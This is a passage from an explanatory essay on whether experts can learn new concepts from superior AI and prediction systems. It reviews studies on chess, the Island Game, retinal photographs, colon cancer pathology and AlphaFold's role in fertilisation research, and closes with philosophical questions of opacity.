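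The researchers turned this into a much simpler test. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in a group of 81 people. A weighted combination of those 11 scored 0.78 on a separate group of 25 people, where guessing would score 0.5. Equivalent tests based on methylation and on the type of cell the DNA came from scored only 0.55 and 0.54.

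Afterwards, people could state the hypothesis that the lengths of DNA fragments from certain regions, especially the share of unusually short ones, help identify Alzheimer's. They had not tested this systematically before, and a laboratory can check it in new patients without using Pleiades.

The finding about fragment length may be wrong. With 25 people in the test group, the 95% interval for the score of 0.78 runs from 0.56 to 0.95, which overlaps heavily with the interval for methylation. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected or some other difference between the groups. If the network also learned that difference, the researchers would have correctly explained a prediction that had little to do with the disease.

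The antibiotic case went further, because the researchers could test their idea in the laboratory. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), Wong, Zheng and colleagues measured whether about 39,000 compounds killed the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether they harmed human cells. They trained networks on the results and used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds. They then searched the promising ones for a part of the molecule that would score highly by itself. Compounds that share such a part form a possible class of antibiotics.

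They tested 283 compounds, and one of the classes worked against strains of the bacterium that resist common antibiotics, including in infected mice. A chemist could then say which chemical structure to look for and design new molecules around it without using the network. Lu and colleagues cite this study and Goodfire's as examples of interpretation giving people new knowledge.

Neither study measured whether doctors or chemists made better judgments after learning the idea, so neither tested concept transfer. But both produced something more useful for teaching than a list of predictions.

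### Finding what already has a name

Interpretability research most easily finds concepts that experts already have. Researchers found charge, distance, force and the shape of an ellipse because they built a probe or a steering direction for them. Even the medical discoveries used familiar concepts in new contexts. Cancer researchers were already studying the lengths of DNA fragments, and chemists routinely classify molecules by the parts they share.

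Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended, but people or language models still have to name the features, and both draw on existing knowledge. The dictionaries for ESMFold reproduced only 86–90% of the variation in the network's numerical representations of individual residues, so an unfamiliar idea could be in the remainder. It could also be spread across many features. AlphaZero's concept vectors didn't need names because grandmasters learned from examples, but it is unclear what the players learned.

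A feature or link that matches nothing in a textbook may be new knowledge, a bad label or noise. Two unsupported links in ESMFold show how hard it is to tell which. One runs from a feature for tight turns to one for contacts between distant parts of the chain. It was unsupported only because the table used to check links had no entry connecting local shapes with distant contacts. The link could be real, since a turn changes where the rest of the chain goes. The other runs from a feature for contacts within helices to one for valine, an amino acid that tends to disrupt helices. That could be a mistake in the label, a quirk of the network or a sign that the network represents where valine is unlikely to appear.

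Liu, Fan and colleagues say that such links need further verification before they can be accepted or rejected. A biologist could first check whether the pattern holds in measured structures that ESMFold was not trained on, and whether it also appears in OpenFold and Boltz-1. If both are true, the biologist could then write the pattern as a rule and run a concept-transfer test with structural biologists.

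## Trials in which people tried to learn from a superior system

Few researchers have tested whether people can learn from a superior system. Apart from the study with AlphaZero and four grandmasters, people have tried to learn from perfect tables of chess endings, from rules that a program derived for a simple game, and from features that researchers found in models of judges' decisions and medical images. Results varied widely. Some of the rules made people play worse, but a 15-minute lesson taught eye doctors to do moderately well at a task they could not do at all before.

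### Perfect tables of chess endings

An endgame database, or tablebase, covers every possible position with a particular small set of chess pieces. A program builds it by starting from every checkmate and working backwards to find the positions from which one side can force a win, until it finds no more. The remaining positions are draws. A player can look up whether a position is won, how many moves the win takes and which move is best.

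A tablebase is an extreme case of answers without concepts, because none of its entries comes with a reason. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) put the number of positions with king and two bishops against king and queen at about a hundred million, even after allowing for symmetry.

John Roycroft, a leading endgame scholar, tried to master the chess ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. He had a complete table of the ending, computed by Ken Thompson of Bell Labs. The table showed that the bishops win from nearly every position, though it can take them 66 moves. They win even from a defensive position that players had believed since 1851 to be a draw. Roycroft studied the ending, and researchers later tested him. According to Michie and Hayes-Michie, he mastered at least part of it but not the whole.

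The trial had no comparison group, and one learner's partial mastery isn't enough to estimate what share of a system's skill people can learn. But Roycroft had to find his own concepts, because the table supplied only moves. The trial therefore suggests that an expert with enough time can learn some but not all of a superior system's skill from its answers alone.

Michie wanted to know what would happen with harder problems. He and Hayes-Michie coined the term "ultra-complex domains" for problems so complex that experts have no effective concepts for them and cannot construct any. Roycroft's partial success suggested that two bishops against a knight was not a clear example, so they moved on to two bishops against a queen. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest solutions in the database and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked that their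 comments not be used publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had awed the players. That may be right, but grandmasters have other reasons to ignore such a request, so the low response is weak evidence about whether they could have learned the ending.

The plan was for a program to find the missing concepts and then teach them to experts. Michie and Hayes-Michie argued that experts can't state most of the rules they use, and that the harder the skill, the more of it is intuitive. A human master instead teaches an apprentice through a carefully ordered series of examples. They wanted computers to learn from experts in this way, and eventually to tutor them. By the end of 1988 the project had made good progress on the computing side, where Stephen Muggleton had written two programs, DUCE and CIGOL, that could invent intermediate concepts to organise raw data. But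 the year's results included no trial in which a player learned the queen ending from a machine.

Other programs of the period did produce readable rules for chess endings, but Ai and colleagues recount that chess experts struggled to understand the decision trees one program had learned, because the trees were too complex. A later program limited each definition to about seven clauses to suit people's short-term memory.

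In 2009 Ivan Bratko and his colleagues Matej Guid, Martin Možina and Aleksander Sadikov in Ljubljana derived instructions for giving checkmate with a bishop and a knight against a lone king, an ending that even strong players sometimes fail to win. Their program learned rules from the tablebase and picked out positions that the rules handled badly. A chess expert then explained, in ordinary chess terms, what mattered in those positions, and the program revised its rules to fit the explanation. This produced an ordered list of goals, such as driving the king towards the correct corner, which a player can pursue by looking a few moves ahead.

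Chess teachers who read the instructions from Bratko's group considered them suitable for teaching. Their opinion is weaker evidence than a measurement of whether students win more often after reading them. Textbooks had also explained this ending long before the tablebase existed, and the expert supplied much of the vocabulary. The group showed how to make a table of perfect play teachable, but not that experts could learn something new from it.

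### Rules that help and rules that harm

Ai and colleagues tested learners on the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The board has three islands with three territories each, and every territory carries one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond exactly to the eight lines of noughts and crosses, but few people notice, so most start with room to improve.

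A program called MIPlain learned three rules for the player who moves first in noughts and crosses. They use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in one move, the player completes a line. To win in two, the player makes a move that gives them two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. To win in three, the player makes exactly one pair, which the opponent has to block, and chooses it so that they can then win in two.

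The researchers proposed that a rule helps people only if it falls inside a "cognitive window" with two bounds. The bound on complexity concerns how many possible rules a learner would have to search through to find the right one. If clauses can follow *m* patterns, use *p* basic terms and contain at most *j* conditions, then the number of possible rules with *n* clauses is about

*mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)*

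In this game *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 4 × 2³ = 32. If *n* is the largest number of clauses that everyone in a group can grasp, a rule from a larger space than *n* clauses allow should do harm, because people will learn only part of it.

For the bound on effort, Ai and colleagues estimated how hard a rule is to apply by counting the symbols a person has to handle. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself. Finding a legal move takes 34 symbols, because the person has to keep both the old board and the new one in mind. A rule should bring no benefit if applying it takes as much effort as working out the answer from the basic rules of the game. The rule for winning in one move fails this test, since "complete a line" is what an untaught player would do anyway. The rule for winning in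 two moves passes, because counting pairs is easier than imagining the opponent's replies.

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 90 people online and randomly divided the 58 with middling initial scores into two groups of 29. Both groups learned what a pair was, answered 15 questions, practised on nine positions with the correct moves shown, and then answered rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. During practice, one group also saw MIPlain's rules as text and pictures.

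| Type of position | Clauses in the rule | Within the bound on complexity | Within the bound on effort | Taught group compared with self-taught group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one | 1 | Yes | No | No better |
| Win in two | 2 | Yes | Yes | Better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three | 7 | No | Yes | Worse (p = 0.005) |

Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The results match the theory in all three cases, but the match supports the theory less than it seems to. Ai and colleagues inferred the limit of two clauses, or 1,024 possible rules, from what the same volunteers wrote about their strategies, rather than setting it in advance. A seven-clause rule comes from a space of about 34 billion possible rules, so it would exceed almost any limit. With only one rule of each type, it is also hard to tell whether the harm came from the rule's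 length or from something else about the hardest positions.

The other trials were inconclusive. One recruited 13 university students, but only nine were suitable for analysis, seven taught and two self-taught, and it found no significant effect. Three earlier trials used ordinary noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect among undergraduates, German middle-school pupils or online volunteers. The researchers thought the adults already knew the game too well and the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

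Few people could put the successful rule into words. Ai and colleagues asked some of the online volunteers to describe the strategy behind particular moves. For winning in two moves, 2 of the taught group's 37 descriptions were good, compared with 1 of the self-taught group's 33. The volunteers had got most of these moves wrong or hesitated over them, so the results make both groups look worse than they were. Even so, the volunteers may have learned a skill, or part of the rule, rather than the whole concept.

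Seven clauses are very few compared with the size of a network like AlphaFold 2. But this limit was found in online volunteers learning an unfamiliar game, and it probably doesn't apply to experts in their own field. A chess master sees "two pairs and no reply" as one familiar pattern, so an expert may find a rule short even if it overwhelms a beginner.

### Explanations written by language models

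Turning a program's rules into clear explanations takes an expert's time. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether language models could do the job instead. The task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test is the one that splits the possible faults most evenly. If the smaller group contains a fraction *p* of them, the test is expected to provide this many bits of information:

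*−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, and a test that separates one from the other seven provides 0.54 bits.

A program learned a strategy for choosing tests. Language models including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then explained the strategy in plain English, and the researchers checked the highest-rated explanations for errors and chose among them. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 practised without explanations, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read short explanations by an expert. All saw feedback on their practice answers. They were then asked to choose the best first test in circuits, in blocked water pipes and in a search through an ordered list. The same strategy works in all three.

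The groups did not differ significantly in any of the three areas (*p* = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* does report that, among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those given the expert's explanations did better at circuits than those who practised alone, while those given the language models' explanations did not. This could be a chance finding, because the researchers looked at several subgroups after the main result came out negative.

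Language models were also poor judges of which explanations would help people learn. As graders, they rated this system's explanations above the handwritten ones from earlier studies, including the Island Game, in which people had learned something. The expert's explanations of the circuit strategy were brief and focused on the main rule, while the language models' were longer and better organised. The grading criteria included depth and detail, which may be exactly what a beginner doesn't need. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones might write better lessons, but a language model's approval of a lesson clearly can't replace testing it on people.

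### A feature that people can name

The game and circuit programs produced rules that researchers only had to explain. A neural network that takes pictures as input produces no such rules, so researchers have to find out what it responds to. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, did this with a network that predicts whether a judge will jail a defendant before trial. Using only the defendant's mug shot, the network accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions.

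To find out which facial features affected a neural network's predictions of who would be jailed, researchers used an image generator to alter faces gradually so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. They then showed the altered faces to people who knew nothing about the network and asked what had changed. According to Bocconi University's *When well groomed face keeps you out jail*, over 30% of participants gave answers that amounted to "well groomed". The procedure also identified a second feature, "heavy-faced".

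Anyone can learn these concepts in seconds, because everyone already knows what the words mean. Their connection to judges' decisions was new. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that neither demographics nor earlier psychological research explains the features, and that people, including experts, did not know about them, even tacitly.

However, the procedure produces a hypothesis without teaching it to anyone. To test concept transfer, researchers would ask lawyers to predict judges' decisions from mug shots, tell half of them about the two features, and compare the groups' predictions for new defendants. The transfer share can't be calculated without scores from before and after such a lesson.

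### A sign of dangerous colon cancer

Pathologists used a feature from a neural network in their own work. *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes how Google researchers trained a network to predict how long patients with colorectal cancer would survive, without specifying which features of the tumour images to use. They then grouped similar-looking patches of tissue and checked which groups had high predicted risk. The highest-risk patches showed tumour cells close to fat cells, a pattern the researchers named the tumour adipose feature. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), which first described the feature, reports that other groups of patches also seemed to predict survival independently, so the feature is only part of what people could learn from the network.

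In 2023, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the machine-learned feature (*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*). Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years of experience, studied example images and practised on some archived cases. They then used ordinary microscopes to examine slides from 258 patients at an Italian hospital, without knowing the patients' outcomes. For each case, they recorded whether the feature was absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

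The pathologists' first judgments agreed in 72% of cases across the four categories, and in 90% on whether the feature was widespread. The 90% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high for a new feature. Pathologists have long checked whether tumours have invaded nearby vessels, but their kappa for this is only 0.23 to 0.28 with the standard stain.

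The feature also predicted survival. Four years after the start of follow-up, 34 of the 63 patients in whom the feature was widespread had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of those with none (95% interval 1.23 to 2.85). Age, sex, tumour grade and other standard measures did not account for the difference. Smaller amounts of the feature made no clear difference to survival, so the useful lesson is to look for large amounts.

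L'Imperio and colleagues therefore showed that experts could learn to recognise a machine-found feature and that their judgments carried useful information, but not how much the pathologists had improved. Nobody asked the two pathologists to estimate patients' survival both before and after the lesson, and the network did not score the same 258 cases, so there is no transfer share for this study either. It is also unclear how well pathologists in general would do, because there were only two learners and they settled their disagreements together before the survival analysis.

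Pathologists might have found the feature without the network. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares it with a sign that other pathologists had noticed independently, in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no supporting tissue in between. The two are strikingly similar, which also makes it more likely that the feature is real and that people can use it.

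### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

The clearest measurement comes from identifying a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, a task with almost no medical use. Ophthalmologists can't do this, but several neural networks can. In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used the task to test whether doctors could learn what such a network had picked up (*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*).

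Researchers trained a network to classify about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes as male or female. Heat maps showed that the parts of each photograph that most influenced its answer were mainly the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Another program altered photographs until the network rated them as more strongly male or female. The "male" versions acquired thick, tube-like shapes resembling vessels, and a sharper disc.

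The researchers used these pictures to come up with 14 specific hypotheses, such as "the vessels have more branches in male eyes". Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. Male eyes had longer vessels with more branches and more branching points, more vessel coverage in the upper outer part of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc. The hypotheses about the disc itself did not hold up.

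Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs then took a test. In each of 100 trials, they saw one male and one female eye side by side and had to pick the male one, without learning whether they were right. They trained for about 15 minutes with a short presentation on the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and then took the test again.

Before the training, both groups were guessing. Afterwards, both were right about two-thirds of the time. Their scores can be compared directly with a network's, because the usual measure of a network's performance here, the area under the curve, equals the chance that it rates a random male eye as more male than a random female eye. For the ophthalmologists and the study's own network, the transfer share is

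*(65.9 − 51.6) ÷ (72.8 − 51.6) ≈ 0.67*

| Learners | Before | After | Network used for comparison | Network's score | Transfer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% | The study's own | 72.8% | 67% |
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% | Best earlier network | 97% | 31% |
| 31 non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% | The study's own | 72.8% | 68% |
| 31 non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% | Best earlier network | 97% | 32% |

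The share of the gap that the doctors closed depends heavily on which network they are compared with. The study's own network scored only 65.8% on photographs from a second source, and the doctors closed the whole gap with it. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything they could from the network. But similar scores don't imply similar knowledge, and this network was weak because it had so little training data. The best earlier network was trained on about 1.8 million photographs. Measured against that one, the doctors closed 31% of the gap, close to the grandmasters' roughly 29%, although the grandmasters worked on specially selected puzzles. The networks were also tested on different sets of photographs, so all of these shares are approximate.

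The remaining gap of 31 percentage points between the doctors and the best network has not yet been explained. The researchers drew their features from the weaker network, and nobody has tried to teach the doctors what the stronger one uses. Another team had already reached about 78% by combining many retinal measurements chosen from clinical knowledge. This suggests that some of the remaining gap involves features that already have names, though a person could hardly apply dozens of measurements by eye.

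Chance can't explain the doctors' gain of 14 points, which is more than nine times its standard error even if the two tests are treated as independent. It is less certain that the features caused the gain, because the training also included 50 pairs with the right answers marked, and people can learn from examples alone, as Roycroft did. Every participant received both the presentation and the pairs, so the study lacks the comparison that Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires. A third group could have seen only the pairs.

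The size of the differences gives some reason to suspect that the examples helped. If a feature follows a bell curve in both sexes, and the averages differ by *d* times the spread, then someone who relies on it will choose correctly between a male and a female eye with probability

*Φ(d ÷ √2)*

where *Φ* gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The best of the five features in the larger set of photographs was the number of branching points, with a *d* of 0.30, which gives 58%. All five together would give about 65% if they were independent. They aren't, because vessels with more branching points also have more branches and greater length, so the true figure is probably lower. Yet people scored 66%. They may have noticed something in the practice pairs that was not in the presentation. This is only suggestive, however, because people don't judge vessels in the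 same way as the software that measured them, and the differences between the sexes were much larger in the first 100 photographs.

The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage over the non-experts before or after the training. Delavari and colleagues compare this to an earlier experiment on telling the sex of day-old chicks, which was thought to take years to learn. Once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to beginners, the beginners did as well as professionals. With both chicks and retinas, finding the feature was the difficult part, and learning it took minutes. In the Island Game, by contrast, a program found the seven-clause rule from examples, but people who read the rule played worse.

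## What working scientists have learned from the models they use

The eye doctors in the retina study had about 15 minutes to learn from a neural network, and each grandmaster saw only a few dozen of AlphaZero's puzzles. Structural biologists, who study the shapes of large molecules, have had AlphaFold 2's predictions since 2021. They have used the predicted shapes to make discoveries, including one about how sperm and eggs recognise each other, but they still can't explain why proteins fold as they do. Hurricane forecasters and drug researchers are in a similar position with the models they use.

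### A discovery about sperm and eggs

To fertilise an egg, a sperm has to stick to it and then merge with it. Over 20 years, geneticists found many proteins that mammals need for this. But they had confirmed only one pair that bind directly to each other, Izumo1 on the sperm and Juno on the egg, according to *Beginning of life* (2024) by IMP, the Vienna research institute that led the new work.

In *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates*, Deneke, Blaha and colleagues (2024) searched for the missing partners with AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold that predicts how several proteins fit together. According to their 2023 preprint, they paired each of four sperm proteins already linked to fertility with about 1,400 other proteins made in zebrafish testes, which required some 5,600 predictions. For each pair, the program gave a confidence score for the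 predicted position of the two proteins relative to each other.

Izumo1 appeared in two of the highest-scoring pairs. One was with Spaca6, which surprised the researchers because the human versions of the two proteins had not seemed to bind in the laboratory. The other was with Tmem81, a protein nobody had characterised. When the researchers entered all three together, the program predicted with high confidence that they form a single complex in both zebrafish and mice.

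The researchers then tested the prediction in animals. Male fish and mice without the Tmem81 gene grew normally but were sterile, and restoring the gene in their testes made them fertile again. In zebrafish sperm that lacked any one of the three proteins, the other two fell to less than a tenth of their normal level or disappeared, which makes sense if the three hold one another in place. When the researchers attached a chemical tag to Tmem81 and used the tag to pull the protein out of zebrafish sperm, Izumo1 and Spaca6 came out with it.

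In zebrafish, the sperm complex binds to an egg protein called Bouncer. In mammals, it binds to an unrelated egg protein called Juno. The egg protein has therefore changed during evolution, while the sperm complex has been conserved.

A student can learn this idea in a few minutes and use it without AlphaFold, for example to predict that males of another vertebrate species will be sterile if they lack Tmem81. The idea has also led to further discoveries. *The SPARK complex forms the molecular basis of vertebrate fertilization* (2026) reports that the three proteins belong to a larger complex that includes two previously unidentified proteins. Disrupting any part of the complex makes male zebrafish and mice sterile.

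AlphaFold helped researchers produce a new concept about fertilisation. They got it by testing AlphaFold's answers in the laboratory, without examining how the network had arrived at them. Knowing the concept doesn't help anyone predict a protein's shape, and a biologist looking for another unknown complex would have to run the program again. Scientists still don't understand why AlphaFold predicts so well, even though some discoveries people make with it are easy to teach.

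A second team found Tmem81 by a different method. In *Deep learning insights into the architecture of the mammalian egg-sperm fusion synapse*, Elofsson, Han and colleagues (2024) searched AlphaFold's database for proteins shaped like Izumo1 and Spaca6. The search returned Tmem81, although its sequence was at most 27% identical to theirs. The team then predicted all 120 possible pairings among 15 human proteins, including each protein with itself, and arrived at a complex of the same three sperm proteins with two from the egg.

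Both teams used AlphaFold-Multimer and would have shared its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Elofsson and colleagues had a better check. They had given the program only sequences, without saying which proteins belong to the sperm and which to the egg. Yet in the predicted complex, the parts that attach to the egg were all on one side and the parts that attach to the sperm were all on the other.

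### What specialists still say about folding

Specialists in protein folding are much less impressed. *Many Ways Out* (2026), a review of how proteins unfold, quotes George Rose and co-workers, who compare AlphaFold to skipping to the last scene of a film: "we know how it ends, but we do not know why."

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, was building neural networks to predict protein structures before AlphaFold 2. In *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?* (McDonough, 2024), he worries that scientists are getting the practical benefits of AI without necessarily gaining the intellectual ones. He is optimistic that people could learn something about the physics of folding from these networks, but calls it "a tall order".

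AlQuraishi and Nazim Bouatta of Harvard Medical School have begun to study how OpenFold, the open reimplementation of AlphaFold 2 that they helped create, learns to predict structures. They examined the structures it produced at different stages of training. It first learned to build one-dimensional versions of folded proteins, then two-dimensional ones, then full shapes. Real proteins don't fold this way, so the finding describes how the network learns rather than a rule of folding.

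Specialists have not settled whether such networks rely on physics or on memory. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral argues that they have largely learned how proteins are related by evolution. Elofsson and Ben-Tal (2026) leave the question open in *What will be the future of computational biology for macromolecules*, but propose a test. They think nobody can claim to have solved the folding problem until a program can predict structures accurately without evolutionary information, whether from an alignment of related proteins or from a language model trained on sequences. This is a sensible standard, because a real protein chain folds without information about its relatives. AlphaFold 2 does not meet it, because its predictions from a single sequence work only for very stable proteins.

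Elofsson and Ben-Tal list several other open questions:

- which range of shapes a protein moves through, and how often it takes each one
- which proteins bind to each other only briefly
- how well programs predict the binding of drug-like molecules unlike those in their training data
- how a mutation affects a protein

The question about mutations shows why we shouldn't assume that a complicated program has much to teach. Biologists already know that a mutation is likely to do harm if it puts an unusual amino acid where nearly all of a protein's relatives have the same one. Elofsson and Ben-Tal think it is unclear how much the latest programs improve on this easily taught rule.

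Specialists have clearly learned from AlphaFold how to build better prediction programs. AlQuraishi recalls that when early neural networks for the task appeared in 2018, many colleagues found them "kind of cute" but thought that really accurate predictions would need physics. AlphaFold 2 proved them wrong, and its published design let other groups build competing programs.

### Why DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team

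The people who built AlphaFold were well placed to look for folding principles inside it, but most have moved to other work. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* summarises a July 2026 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had broken up the team. Some researchers moved to projects based on Gemini, Google's large language model, or to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Others went to Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind researchers credited on the original AlphaFold papers had left the company, and John Jumper was moving to Anthropic.

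Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, told the Financial Times that the company had spent nine years organising projects around "grand challenges" with concrete goals, and that this strategy had "evolved". DeepMind now also wants to build general systems that assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

Money may also have contributed to the breakup of the AlphaFold team. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that the decision to give AlphaFold away had caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. DeepMind told the magazine that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, so the change was gradual.

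Scientists outside DeepMind were not surprised. John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest, told Scientific American that DeepMind had chosen protein structure because it offered a clear way to show whether the company had succeeded. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group developed some of the methods that led to AlphaFold, asked why anyone would keep going after finishing.

Their reaction makes sense if the job was to predict structures, which is all CASP measures. A team that had set out to explain folding would still have had work to do. The break-up therefore isn't evidence that the people who knew AlphaFold best had looked for new principles in it and found none.

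### Hurricane forecasters

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have had much less time to learn from AI, since they began using the new models as guidance only during the 2025 season. Michigan Public (2025) reports that they cited DeepMind's model in many of their written forecast discussions, particularly those about Hurricane Melissa. Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science operations officer, told the National Weather Service that AI models identified Melissa's likely track and strength very early, although traditional models did better on some other storms.

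Hogsett describes AI as one more tool alongside the physics-based models. The two kinds of model make different errors, so forecasters can compare them to judge how uncertain a forecast is. AI models are also so fast that the centre may soon have thousands of possible outcomes for each storm.

Hogsett gives no rule for when a forecaster should overrule an AI model, but the 2025 errors show that the official forecasts often differed from DeepMind's. Three days ahead in the Atlantic, the average official error was 14.9 nautical miles larger than DeepMind's. By the triangle inequality, the two forecasts were at least that far apart on average, and probably much farther. The averages don't show how often a forecaster deliberately overruled the model, because some of the difference could come from forecasts made before the centre was using AI guidance, or from blending several models.

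Hogsett also says the official forecast is more accurate than any individual model, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports the opposite for nearly every time range in the Atlantic in 2025.

By Hogsett's account, forecasters have so far learned mostly how the new models behave and where they are strong or weak. This knowledge is useless to a forecaster who doesn't have the models. A new concept would be a rule about the weather itself, such as a pattern of winds that makes a storm turn earlier than forecasters used to expect, and Hogsett mentions none. James Franklin, a former forecaster at the centre, told Michigan Public that AI models are "something like a black box". Forecasters are used to seeing how a physics-based model processes wind, pressure, humidity and sea temperature. Hogsett says researchers are working on ways to show why an AI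 model gives a particular answer, and expects a more complete account in a few years.

Forecasters might have picked up a skill they can't describe. They see DeepMind's prediction and then watch what the storm does, often more than a hundred times in a season. Roycroft partly mastered a chess ending from a table that gave only moves, and forecasters might learn in a similar way. Their published errors can't show whether they have, because they now make every forecast with AI guidance in front of them. Research on forecasters tends not to test this either. The studies that McGovern (2025) presented to a meeting at the European weather centre examine whether and why forecasters trust AI guidance, but a forecaster can have good reasons to trust a model without learning anything about storms from it.

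### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Some drug researchers accept predictions they can't explain, as long as they can test them. *When AI predicts what works, but not why* (People's Daily Online, November 2026) reports that the biophysicist Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made this case at the 2026 World Laureates Forum in Shanghai. He said that "biology is working with black boxes all the time". Scientists don't understand every step of how familiar painkillers work, and regulators ask for evidence that a drug is safe and effective, not for a complete account of its mechanism.

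Daniela Rhodes, a structural biologist at the same event, agreed that treatments have often come before explanations. But Rhodes stressed that even a very good prediction from AlphaFold is "not the absolute truth", and that every drug needs rigorous trials whether a chemist or an AI system designed it.

Levitt and Rhodes disagreed about how far prediction could go. Levitt expects that within a decade researchers will be able to try a drug on computer models of 1,000 virtual patients before giving it to people. Rhodes called this "science fiction still", because trials have often focused on men and researchers know too little about how drugs affect everyone else. Levitt, too, thinks the main obstacle is a lack of clinical data, and that simulations can't replace trials.

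Levitt's argument is a good reason to use predictions that nobody can explain, but not to stop looking for explanations. A trial shows whether one drug works, but a chemist who knows why it works can design the next one. The researchers who used neural networks to find a new class of antibiotics gained this kind of knowledge.

Bouatta expects similar benefits from a better understanding of protein folding. Misfolded proteins contribute to many diseases of the nervous system, and Bouatta told McDonough that knowing the physics of folding would "radically improve" our ability to think about these diseases and how to treat them.

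Drug companies may still not want to pay for that research. Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain*, a column from when AlphaFold's predictions for most human proteins came out, argues that a missing protein structure very rarely holds up a drug project. About 85% of drugs that enter clinical trials fail, typically because researchers chose the wrong target or the drug does something they didn't foresee. A new principle of folding would do little to solve either problem, at least in the short run.

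### Few people are looking

Biologists can look up more than 200 million of AlphaFold's predictions for free, so few have a practical reason to learn to predict protein shapes themselves. The Biophysical Society's *What is the post-AlphaFold era* reports that many now present AlphaFold's structures at scientific meetings as hypotheses that help them choose their next experiment. Deneke and colleagues worked this way, and they discovered what Tmem81 does without needing to know how AlphaFold had connected it to Izumo1.

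Some scientists choose on principle to predict without explaining. *The new era of predictive biology* (Kimmel, 2026) describes a new field whose main task is predicting the results of experiments, and whose researchers are willing to do without a map of how each molecule affects the others. They would spend more of their budgets on varied data for training models. Kimmel expects companies rather than universities to lead the field, because it needs large amounts of data and computing power. A company that can sell a drug or a diagnostic test has less reason to pay someone to extract teachable concepts from its model.

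Bayes' rule shows how little one can conclude from the lack of new folding principles if few people have looked for them. Let *p* be the probability, before any search, that the network contains a teachable principle, and let *s* be the chance that the search so far would have found it. If the search has found nothing, the probability becomes

*p × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − p × s)*

Suppose *p* is 50%. Finding nothing would cut the probability to 9% after a thorough search with a 90% chance of success, but only to 47% after a casual search with a 10% chance.

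The search inside folding networks looks closer to the casual one. The most detailed studies of how these networks work date from 2026, and the one that tested how the networks build a shape covered only short stretches of protein chain. Outside researchers have also had limited access to some networks. DeepMind released the weights of AlphaFold 3 only in late 2024, and only for academic research.

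Working scientists' experience is better evidence on the narrower question of whether experts learn new principles simply by using a model's answers. Structural biologists have used AlphaFold 2's predictions for five years, and those who write about folding still describe its physics as unsolved. If using the predictions were enough to teach people how proteins fold, some of these biologists would probably have noticed by now.

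Chess players have a much stronger incentive than structural biologists to learn from machines. They may not consult a computer during a tournament game, so a grandmaster who learns an idea from AlphaZero can win games with it. Structural biologists face no such restriction, and even at CASP, the field's structure prediction competition, most teams now build on AlphaFold.

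## Whether prediction without understanding counts as scientific knowledge

Structural biologists who look up a protein's shape in AlphaFold's database usually treat the prediction as fact. Philosophers disagree about whether it is scientific knowledge, since nobody can explain why AlphaFold predicts that shape. The answer determines whether a system like AlphaFold counts as a better scientist than the experts or only as a better instrument.

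### Hidden from whom?

Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009) gives the usual definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person *X* at a time *t* if *X* does not know, at *t*, every element of the process that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially epistemically opaque to *X* if *X*'s nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements.

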